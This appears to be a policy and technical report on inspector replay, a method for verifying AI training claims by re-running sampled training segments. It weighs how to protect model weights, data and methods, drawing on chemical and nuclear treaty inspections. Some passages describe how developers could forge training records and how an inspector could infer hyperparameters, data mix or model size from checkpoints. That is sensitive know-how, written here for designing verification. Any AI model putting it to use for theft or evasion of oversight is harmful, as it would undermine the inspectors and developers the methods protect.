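# Protecting model weights, training data and methods when inspectors re-run AI training

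## What is inspector replay, and which secrets does it put at risk?

Inspector replay is a proposed way to check an AI developer's claims about how it trained a model. The inspector picks a few short stretches of the training run, re-runs them, and compares the results with those the developer recorded during training. A match is evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for monitoring large training runs, lists facts that an inspector could establish this way. They include the total computing power used to train a model, whether its training text contained code for cyberattacks, and how much of the training used reinforcement learning. A regulator or the parties to a treaty could enforce limits on any of these.

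A re-run requires a copy of the model, its training data and its training code, which are the things a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal.

No treaty uses replay today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods for regulators and treaty negotiators, rates the approach "requires R&D". Interest has grown, however. In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies said in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace frontier AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Pilot work is small so far. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's trial recomputation system on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial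 testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes sixteen H100 chips fitted with monitoring equipment for an independent team to attack. Lucid says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

### What a training run consists of

A neural network's weights are a very long list of numbers that determine its output for each input. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of examples from the training data, measure how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and calculate which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Together, these directions make up the gradient, which software called the optimizer uses to update the weights. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times over weeks or months.

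Most optimizers store information from earlier training steps, called the optimizer state. Adam, one of the most common, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight and uses them to decide how far to move that weight. Two machines that start from the same weights and batch will produce different updates if their averages differ, so a checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume, has to hold the optimizer state as well as the weights. A single checkpoint for a large model can take up terabytes.

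Training also involves random choices, which set the starting weights and usually the order of the data. A computer generates these choices from a starting number, called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate the same choices again.

Together, these pieces form a record from which someone could repeat the run. Shavit calls this record a training transcript and writes it as T = {M, D, W}. M is the settings, the seed and anything else needed to repeat the run, D is the batches of data in the order they were used, and W is the checkpoints saved during the run. One replay uses only part of the transcript. These replay inputs are a starting checkpoint, the data for the chosen steps, the code and the settings.

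### How a replay works

The developer trains as usual and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It then uses hashes so that it cannot later change the record unnoticed. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An outsider also cannot work back from the hash to the file. Handing over the hash is called a commitment because it fixes the file's content without revealing it.

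Next the inspector chooses which segments to re-run. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for auditing training done by an outside provider, has the provider commit before anyone draws the sample, so that it cannot alter a segment's end points after learning that the segment will be re-run. A developer who knew the choice in advance could go further, training only those segments honestly and inventing the rest.

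Write Wᵢ for the checkpoint at step i and Wᵢ₊ₖ for the one the developer saved k steps later. The inspector checks both against their hashes, loads Wᵢ, runs k steps on the recorded batches, and arrives at its own version, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

where the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers and ε is a small tolerance. The inspector's conclusion, pass or fail, is the verdict.

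The match is only approximate because chips round their arithmetic and may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Each step builds on the one before, so the tiny differences grow and two honest repeats of the same segment give increasingly different results.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a working version of replay for scientists who want to verify each other's models. They cut each run into segments of 50 steps. For every segment, they measured the error by dividing the gap between the recorded and replayed end points by the distance the weights had moved. An error of 0 is a perfect match, while an error of 1 means the gap is as large as the segment's movement, which happens when a forger files the same checkpoint as both the start and end of a segment it never trained. To set the tolerance, the checking scientist replayed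 segments of their own run and allowed ten times the largest error. For one type of image model, whose calculations vary a good deal between executions, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A tolerance near the top of that range can let a forgery pass. In one forged run, a segment in which only the first 35 of the 50 steps were genuine passed with an error of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65.

Sampling makes up for some of this. By their formula, checking 29 random segments gives a 95 percent chance of catching a run of which a tenth was never computed. But their models had at most about 500,000 weights, so the measured errors are of little use for predicting how tight a tolerance a frontier model would permit.

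A pass establishes a fairly narrow claim. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers customers who pay a provider to adapt a model, defines it exactly: the final checkpoint came from running a stated number of steps, with stated settings, on a stated dataset, from starting weights whose hash the customer already trusts. To establish even this, the inspector must confirm that the segments form one continuous run ending at the declared model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol omits this check, so a cheat could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another.

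Outright forgery of the training transcript is also an open problem. Inspector replay builds on a 2021 scheme by Hengrui Jia and colleagues for proving who trained a model, and later researchers found ways to fool that scheme. Shavit considers the treaty case harder, because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the fake than the original training cost. Replaying a declared run also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task with its own methods.

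### What there is to steal

Anyone who copies the final weights has the model without paying to train it, and can run it privately, adapt it to new uses or remove its safety training. Shavit notes that the weights can then spread undetectably. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is also valuable, because a thief who has the optimizer state too can continue training from it.

Developers pay to collect, filter and license training data, and to have experts write examples. A thief could use the data to train a competing model. The data may also contain personal information or customers' documents, in which case the theft harms people who had no part in the inspection.

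Replay also puts algorithmic secrets at risk. These are the unpublished knowledge of how to train well, including the model's architecture, the proportions of the data mix, the optimizer settings, and the code that keeps thousands of chips busy. Someone who learns them does not get a model but can train better ones with the same chips, and the advantage carries over to later models. These secrets can also be small enough for an inspector to memorize, such as a page of settings, whereas stealing a checkpoint means moving terabytes out of a guarded building.

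### Two parties with reason to distrust each other

The danger of theft depends on who is inspecting. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that people who draw on nuclear history tend to confuse two kinds of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a state's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, while arms control treaties let states check on each other. Replay could serve either purpose. A national regulator answers to the same courts as the company it inspects and normally has no model of its own to improve. An inspector from a rival state, however, works for a government whose companies compete with the developer.

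In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes a worst case in which each side is a government working with all of its domestic companies, and both have the best hackers in the world. The developer's side wants to break the agreement without being noticed, and the inspector's side wants to steal weights, code and training data. A verification system has to stop both, and should leave the developer's facility no easier to break into than it was before.

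That sounds like a demand for perfect security. Cankaya argues that it is not, using an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, the covert adversary. This is a party that will cheat or steal only if it expects to get away with it. States in a treaty fit the description reasonably well, because each wants the other to go on complying. Such a party holds back when

p × C > G

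where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain. If the other side catches nine attempts in ten, the penalty need be only slightly larger than the prize. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the prize. An open enemy can attack again and again until something works, but a covert one loses the first time it fails to stay hidden, so a defender can stack up several imperfect alarms and let them add up.

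This reasoning has weak points. A government can rehearse its attack in secret on a copy of the equipment, as Cankaya concedes, and try it for real only once it works reliably. Detection is also less clear-cut than it looks in the formula. A check might fail because of cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or software that misjudged an unusual case. C shrinks if the guilty party can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement collapses under false accusations if the inspector treats every glitch as a violation. Replay is especially exposed to this problem because even honest results differ, and somebody has to decide how to treat a segment that lands just outside the tolerance. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of deeper investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

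Deterrence also seems to protect the inspector better than it protects the developer. A developer who runs forbidden training must keep it hidden for weeks across a great many chips, so random checks have many chances to find it. A thief only has to get the weights out once. If the developer discovers the theft a month later, it can retaliate, but it cannot get the secret back. For the developer, a good chance of catching the thief is a poor substitute for equipment that prevents leaks.

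### Evidence the inspector cannot be free to read

A commitment protects the secrets only until the replay begins, because training can't be re-run from a hash. The computer needs the real checkpoint, batches and code, so all three kinds of secret have to be in one place at the same time. An inspector who controls that place can copy them, while a developer who controls it can report a match whatever the result was.

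Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether less revealing evidence could expose tampering. Alongside the replays, each scientist submitted 15 or 16 summary figures per training step, such as the size and spread of the gradient, in place of the weights. Software trained on honest figures could detect some kinds of tampering. But when a forger stopped training early and filled the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of genuine figures, the software rated the forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Only re-running the segments exposed these forgeries, and re-running them requires the weights and the data.

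So the inspector needs evidence that the developer cannot let it read. Shavit expects developers to refuse to reveal weights, data or settings, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could itself compromise sensitive information. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) calls for methods that are "trusted, visible, and confidential". Shavit proposes running the replay on isolated computers that both sides trust and telling the inspector only the verdict.

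## What would an inspector learn by re-running part of a training run?

What an inspector learns depends on how much of the replay they can see. An inspector who can open every file on the machine gets the model, a sample of its training data and most of the developer's methods, while one who sees only the word "pass" learns almost nothing. With partial access, an expert can often work out things the developer meant to withhold.

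In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters (another name for weights) on 30 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Each step uses 60 million tokens, so the run takes 500,000 steps. The inspector asks to replay 100 of them.

The starting checkpoint needs 14 bytes for each parameter. Two bytes store the weight in a 16-bit format that chips process quickly, and four store a more precise copy, because many updates are too small to change the 16-bit value. The other eight store the two running averages kept by the Adam optimizer. The whole checkpoint is 14 terabytes (TB). The 100 batches contain 6 billion tokens, or about 24 gigabytes (GB) at four bytes per token.

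The replay therefore exposes 0.02 percent of the training data and all of the weights at that point in the run. If the inspector replayed 50 steps instead, the computing and the exposed data would both halve, but the 14 TB checkpoint would still expose all of the weights.

### What an expert could infer from each input

The sizes below belong to the same example, and those for code and settings are rough guesses.

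| Replay input | Size | What an expert could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 TB | A copy of the model at that step; the number and width of its layers |
| Optimizer state | 8 TB | Which weights matter most; how to resume training without a setback |
| Ordered data | 24 GB | The documents themselves, the share from each source, any deliberate ordering |
| Data-loading code | Megabytes or less | Where the data comes from, how the developer filters it, the mix planned for the rest of the run |
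| Model code | Megabytes or less | The architecture and any unpublished changes to it |
| Parallelism layout: how the developer divides the model and each batch among chips | Kilobytes | The size of the original cluster and how the developer keeps it busy |
| Custom kernels: small programs tuned to one type of chip | Megabytes or less | Which chips and number formats the developer uses, and how it makes each step cheaper |
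| Learning-rate schedule: how large the updates are at each stage | Kilobytes | The planned length of the run; settings that took many experiments to find |
| Seeds | A few bytes | Almost nothing alone; together with the full dataset and the code, the order of the data |

The optimizer state would help a thief continue the run, and it can also help show which weights matter most. One of Adam's two averages tracks the squared gradient of each weight. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses that average as a low-compute substitute for the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. Engineers use such measures to decide which weights they can remove when they shrink a model.

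An inspector who sees only a small sample of the data can also work out the mix, meaning the share that comes from each source, even though most of the documents stay hidden. The 100 batches contain about 1.5 million sequences of 4,096 tokens. If the developer shuffles its data and each sequence comes from one source, the inspector can count the sequences and estimate the share of a source that supplies a tenth of the data to within about 0.05 percentage points. This matters because most frontier developers keep their mix secret, as *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a good mix can produce a much better model in fewer steps.

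The developer can avoid some of this exposure by sharing only what the replay uses. To replay 100 steps, the inspector needs 100 learning rates and the finished batches, but not the formula for the whole schedule or the code that filtered and mixed the data. Without that code, though, the inspector can't check how the developer chose the data, which some agreements might require.

### Why two adjacent checkpoints reveal more than one

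A replay starts from one checkpoint and computes the next, so anyone who can see inside it gets both checkpoints and every set of weights in between. The two checkpoints are most useful to an inspector when the developer has withheld the training settings or data.

Many developers use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, writes its update as

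Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηûₜ − ηλWₜ

where W is the weights, η the learning rate, û the direction that AdamW computes from its running averages, and λ the strength of the shrinking. Rearranging gives

ûₜ = −(Wₜ₊₁ − Wₜ)/η − λWₜ

Anyone with two consecutive sets of weights and the two settings can therefore calculate the direction of the update exactly. An inspector who has both sets of weights and the optimizer state, but not the settings, can compute û and solve the same equation for η and λ. Each of the trillion weights gives one equation, and two equations would be enough to find both settings. Keeping the settings file secret therefore doesn't hide these settings from someone who holds two consecutive full checkpoints.

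An inspector can also work out gradients from the optimizer states. Adam updates its average of past gradients by a fixed rule, so comparing two consecutive averages gives the gradient of the batch between them. Training text can sometimes be recovered from a gradient. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) rebuilt text from the combined gradient of 16 examples, and still recovered meaningful fragments when they combined 128. A batch in the worked example holds nearly 15,000 sequences, more than a hundred times as many, and their results don't suggest that anyone could recover documents from its gradient. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller and more specialized dataset, is more exposed because it often uses much smaller batches.

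The exact calculation also fails when many steps separate the checkpoints. Ding fitted smooth curves through checkpoints of a 70-million-parameter model, saved 250 to 1,000 steps apart, and recovered how strongly the updates lined up with the existing weights with 92 to 94 percent accuracy. This is a single summary quantity, which contains far less information than the full update.

But a widely spaced pair of checkpoints can still reveal something about the data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) took a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searched public text for examples whose gradients point from the first weights toward the second. A model trained on 1,000 of these examples reached 80 percent accuracy on a news-sorting task, compared with 65 percent for random examples and 88 percent for the real data. By their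 measure of similarity, though, the chosen text was hardly closer to the real data than random text was, so a thief would get a working substitute for the dataset but not the documents in it.

Huang and colleagues used the same kind of pair to estimate the data mix. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on sets of 5,000 examples mixed in known proportions, then tried to recover the proportions from the weights. Their estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for a guess of equal shares. The method required labeled samples from the same source as the training data, which a spy may not have. Extra checkpoints from the middle of the run didn't help, because estimates based on them were worse than those based on points interpolated between the two ends of the run.

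Adjacent checkpoints also let an inspector test whether a model was trained on a particular document. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measured how much better a model predicts a given text than text it has never seen. On average, this advantage peaked at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the text, then faded. The effect appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters and was clearer in the larger ones. They meant the test to catch developers who lie about their data, but someone with stolen checkpoints could use it to learn whether a developer trained on a certain book or database, and roughly when.

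### Early, middle and final checkpoints

A checkpoint from early in the run saves a thief little, because most of the training is still to come. In the worked example, a checkpoint saved at step 5,000 has had 1 percent of its training, and the thief would have to pay for the other 99 percent. The code that comes with it may be just as valuable as the code for a later segment, so replaying an early segment protects most of the value of the finished weights but not the methods.

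A checkpoint from halfway through training is a working but weaker model. A thief who also has the optimizer state, the code and enough data can finish the training using half the computing the developer will use for the whole run.

The final checkpoint is either the product or the base from which the developer makes it. Someone who only wants to run the model needs just the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 of the 14 TB.

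Although a developer would prefer inspectors to stay near the beginning, the inspector has to be able to choose segments from the whole run, because a cheat would put forbidden training wherever the inspector never looks. On average, a single random segment starts halfway through the run, and the latest of five starts about 83 percent of the way through. With 29 segments, the sample size from Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the latest starts at about 97 percent. In the worked example, those 29 segments would expose only 0.58 percent of the data, but they would also expose a nearly finished model.

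### Four levels of exposure

Proposals differ in how much the inspector sees. The most exposed arrangement is a full view, in which the inspector holds the checkpoints, data and code. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can trust the inspector to keep these safe, and they leave confidentiality to later work. Even with a full view, the inspector does not see the data outside the sampled segments, the developer's other models or what the developer learned from failed experiments.

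In a code-only inspection, the inspector reads the code and settings while the weights and data stay sealed inside the machine. Inspectors have good reason to ask for this, since a replay is worthless if the code contains a hidden routine that copies in the expected answer. But reading the code exposes the developer's methods, and Shavit warns that developers may find showing source code to an inspector unacceptable. An accident at the AI company Anthropic shows how much rivals can learn from code alone. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update of its programming tool Claude Code exposed the tool's full architecture, unreleased features and internal data on model performance. That leak involved the code of a product, whereas training code would show how to build the model.

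The next level down is metadata only. In Shavit's design, the developer reports hashes of its settings, its checkpoints and its training examples in order, and may also have to report the distances between checkpoints so that the inspector can decide where to look. The weights, documents and code all stay secret, but the metadata is more informative than it seems:

- Anyone can hash a file they already have. If the developer hashes each training example separately, an inspector can hash millions of public documents and look for exact matches.
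- Repeated hashes show which examples the model trained on more than once.
- The learning rate scales every AdamW update, so the distances between evenly spaced checkpoints tend to rise and fall with it. A list of them gives the rough shape of the schedule.

Adding a different secret random number to each example before hashing it prevents the inspector from matching examples or counting repeats. The distances are harder to disguise if the inspector needs them.

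At the lowest level, the inspector is shown only the verdict, but will usually also know how many chips the replay used and how long it took. Everything else stays secret unless it leaks through a pattern of verdicts or through the equipment's emissions. The think tank IFP describes automatic spot checks of this kind, which would re-run a small part of a data center's work without showing the inspector any sensitive data. IFP says that neither these checks nor other verification technologies are mature.

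### Estimating a model's size from the run time

Chip count and run time are enough for a decent estimate of the model's size. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token: roughly 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use this rule to calculate the computing behind hundreds of models. It also works backward:

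N ≈ (chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization) / (6 × tokens)

N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for any one token. Many large models are divided into sections called experts and use only a few of them at a time, so N can be much smaller than the total number of parameters. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic.

Suppose replaying 6 billion tokens takes 9,000 seconds (two and a half hours) on 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Shavit puts an H100's peak speed at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the inspector could assume 40 percent utilization, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does for large AI companies. The chips would then have performed 3.6 × 10²¹ useful operations. At six operations per parameter per token, dividing by 36 billion gives 100 billion active parameters. If the inspector also learns that the checkpoint takes up 14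 TB, and so holds about 1 trillion parameters at 14 bytes each, it can work out that the model uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, a design choice the developer may never have published.

Utilization is the weak point of the estimate. At 30 percent the answer would be 75 billion, and at 50 percent 125 billion. Very long sequences need extra operations that the rule ignores, and the time spent loading the checkpoint would inflate the result further. Better predictions of utilization would give a spy a more accurate estimate, but inspectors have a legitimate use for them. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best achievable utilization as an open problem in verification, because inspectors need it to check that declared work accounts for all of a data center's computing.

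A developer could make its model's size harder to infer by keeping the cluster busy for a fixed period whatever the size, though this would waste chip time. The tactic wouldn't help if the agreement limited total training compute. If a developer declares its total operations and token count, the inspector can already calculate the number of active parameters by dividing operations by tokens and then by 6.

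### Are the methods worth more than the weights?

The evidence is mixed on how much a rival would gain from learning a developer's methods, and the answer partly depends on how close the model is to the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning came from computing power, from progress shared across the field and from advantages particular to its developer. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. The training compute of the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in methods were worth a factor of 7.5. By this account, a rival who stole only the methods would still lack the most important input, computing power, while a rival who stole the weights would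 have a model that was already trained.

Methods mattered more further from the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. The compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

The comparison probably understates the value of methods to the leading developers. It counts a larger training run as scale, but a company can complete such a run only if it knows how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and much of that knowledge is in the parallelism layout and kernels. The estimate of each developer's advantage also doesn't isolate methods, because it includes the effects of good data and help from stronger models. The data end in early 2025.

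Companies' computing budgets suggest that methods are expensive to discover. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Less than half of that went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Many of the lessons from this research presumably end up in the code and settings of the next large run, where a replay would expose them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking for government help against espionage at the time, so he had reason to choose a large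 figure.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, offers a way to estimate how much a rival would gain from learning a developer's methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year. A rival who was a year behind and learned all the methods at once could therefore train the same model with about a third of the compute it would otherwise need. RAND also considers methods harder to guard than weights, because an insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Some of a developer's innovations can also be seen in the weights.

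Stolen weights lose value quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about fourfold each year, so a thief saves less by stealing an older model. The thief also has to pay to run the model, which at large scale can cost more than training it. IFP estimated in 2026 that Chinese and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by around eight months. Stealing a model already on sale may therefore gain a thief no more than about eight months, although companies also hold stronger models that they haven't released.

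Nobody can test these estimates against a known theft of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen weights as of December 2025. The estimates also treat weights and methods separately, whereas an inspector with a full view of a replay would get both. A thief with only the methods would need to train a model from the beginning, and one with only a half-trained checkpoint would need to work out how to continue, but a thief with both could finish the run.

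## What can inspectors on site be allowed to see?

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem at chemical plants and missile factories. Inspectors may have to enter a building full of secrets unrelated to the treaty, and the owner wants to let them in without revealing those secrets. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the owner must admit the inspectors, but the two sides agree on where they go, what they see and what they take away.

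The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules on what inspectors may see. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

### The rules for chemical plants

A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of a particular site. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country and must give them access within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

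The host may protect anything sensitive that is unrelated to chemical weapons. The permitted methods include:

- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- logging off computers and turning off data displays;
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether chemicals listed in the treaty, or their breakdown products, are present;
- random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings and enter only those;
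- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas.

A host could abuse these rights by covering whatever it wanted to hide, so the convention pairs them with duties. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means. It must also try to show that anything it covered has an innocent use, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors start with the least intrusive methods they think will work, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

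None of this guarantees an answer, because a host can make a reasonable effort and still leave the inspectors unconvinced. The inspectors can say so in their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far it allowed them to do their job.

The Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives the agency's inspectors wider access to nuclear sites, sets a firmer minimum. The British version, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2018), lets Britain ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, or to prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons. But these arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to resolve questions about whether Britain's declarations are correct and complete. Britain can also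 tell the agency in advance which places may need managed access. A similar list would be useful at a training site, because a developer that had already named its sensitive rooms and files would have to explain any it added on the day of an inspection.

### Measuring missiles at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, had some of the most intrusive verification in nuclear arms control, according to Panda. Yet at two plants the inspectors never went inside. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of a missile assembly plant in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, from July 1988. The Soviets could keep as many at a rocket motor plant in Magna,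 Utah. The inspectors monitored the gates around the clock and patrolled the perimeter.

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, which, according to FAS, measured the second stage's length and diameter while the missile stayed in its railcar. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened to look at the missile directly. In Utah, the Soviet inspectors checked any vehicle carrying a missile stage or cargo above an agreed size of 3.68 by 1.02 meters, and FAS notes that American escorts confirmed their measurements.

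The two governments still argued about how to take measurements after they had agreed on what to measure. Soviet officials had to approve the scanner's technical documents, equipment and procedures, and the scanner was not ready until January 1990. In late February, the officials raised concerns about its magnetic tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. In March, three railcars carrying missiles left unscanned, and the US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes, and according to FAS the scanner was working by the end of the month. While it was out of use, the Americans still measured the railcars by hand and had one canister opened.

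Anyone planning a replay would face a problem similar to the dispute over tape storage. A recorded X-ray image can contain far more than the length and diameter of one missile stage, so it matters who keeps the recording even when both sides accept the measurement.

### What to show and what to cover at a training site

For a replay to mean anything, the inspector needs to know that the operators load the committed files, that the machines in the room really perform the calculation, and that the verdict reflects its result. The treaty tools suggest a division along these lines:

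| Part of the site | What the inspector must see | What the developer can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | The whole room that holds the replay machines, including the spaces under the floor and above the ceiling | Offices, laboratories and server halls with no connection to the replay |
| Screens | The hashes, the numbers of the chosen segments and the verdict | Code, settings, file names and graphs of the model's progress |
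| Logs | The dated list of commitments; which jobs ran on which chips, and when; who entered the replay room | Project names, results and notes |
| Staff | The operators who load the files and start the replay; an engineer who can explain a failed match | Researchers and other employees |
| Cables | Every network and power cable attached to the replay machines, traced to its other end | The data passing through them; cables elsewhere on the site |

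The cables need particular attention because a hidden one could connect the replay machines to a computer elsewhere on the site. That computer could store the checkpoint the developer recorded and send it back as the "result" of the replay. The inspector would see busy machines and a perfect match, even though nobody had repeated the training. To rule this out, the inspector has to trace or unplug each cable and check for wireless equipment, but does not need to read any traffic. These checks also protect the developer, since someone could use a hidden connection to copy the weights off the machines.

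The job log helps the inspector check that the chosen segments belong to one continuous run. If the log doesn't account for a week on the same chips, the developer might have trained something else in between. The developer can replace project names with numbers, as long as each job keeps the same number throughout.

Random selective access works well for rooms. Suppose a site has 20 server halls and the developer has hidden forbidden equipment in one of them. An inspector who picks five halls at random has a 25 percent chance of finding it, while the other 15 halls stay closed. If the developer has hidden equipment in four halls, the chance of finding at least some of it rises to 72 percent.

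Inspectors can use the same method to choose random segments of a training run to replay, but it protects much less. When they choose random halls, secrets in the other halls stay hidden, whereas every checkpoint contains the complete model as it stood at that step.

Partial uncovering has a similar limit. A developer can show that a covered rack plays no part in the replay by lifting the cover far enough to reveal that no cable reaches it, but revealing only part of the code does not give the same assurance. An inspector who has read 99 of 100 files cannot rule out that the last one contains a routine that copies in the expected answer.

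Conversations with staff are harder to limit than documents. When the result of a re-run segment differs from the original by more than the tolerance, the inspector will want an engineer to explain why, and an honest explanation may reveal an unpublished training method. Putting questions in writing would help because the developer could review each answer before the inspector sees it, but it would also give a dishonest developer time to invent a false one.

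### What cannot be measured from outside

The inspection at Votkinsk worked because the banned missile differed in size from the permitted one and every finished missile had to leave through the gate. A limit on total training compute comes closest to allowing this kind of inspection. An inspector could count chips as they entered a data center and calculate, without seeing any code, the most computing it could do. For example, 1,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days.

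Breaking many other rules leaves no such outward sign. A developer could train one model on code for cyberattacks and another without it, using the same chips, the same amount of electricity and the same number of days. An inspector needs evidence about the training data to tell them apart. The developer can also use a forbidden model inside the building or send it out over a network, so it doesn't have to leave by truck.

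The convention's rules on departures would suit a training site poorly for the same reason. Inspectors may log, photograph and search commercial vehicles leaving a suspected chemical weapons site, but they may not search people. The 14 TB checkpoint in the earlier example would fit on a single large hard drive that a person could carry, so the inspectors and the developer would each want to search the other's people.

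An inspector also cannot tell what a chip is calculating by standing next to it. A screen shows whatever its software produces, and the developer's software writes the logs. At Votkinsk, the Americans avoided relying on Soviet equipment by installing their own scanner, which the Soviets had first examined. A replay would need either computers that both sides trust or a device that examines the secret files and displays only the result.

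A delay before access would hinder AI inspectors less than chemical inspectors. A chemical plant might use the 108 hours before access to remove or clean up evidence. An AI developer could rearrange its machines in that time, but it could not alter the checkpoints it had already committed to, so the delay would help it only if the committed record was forged from the start.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

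In 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises to assess risks. None of the agreements that the companies and evaluators described included re-running training, but they did give the evaluators access to some of the secrets that a re-run would expose.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that an evaluator who sees only the finished model will miss problems that arise earlier in development or while the company uses the model internally.

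Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, and that some information, such as compute and training details, was commercially sensitive. The team's six members use equipment and workspace supplied by Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

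METR began working at Anthropic in August and took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and AI use.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so it was up to the company to keep the redactions narrow. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic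 had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

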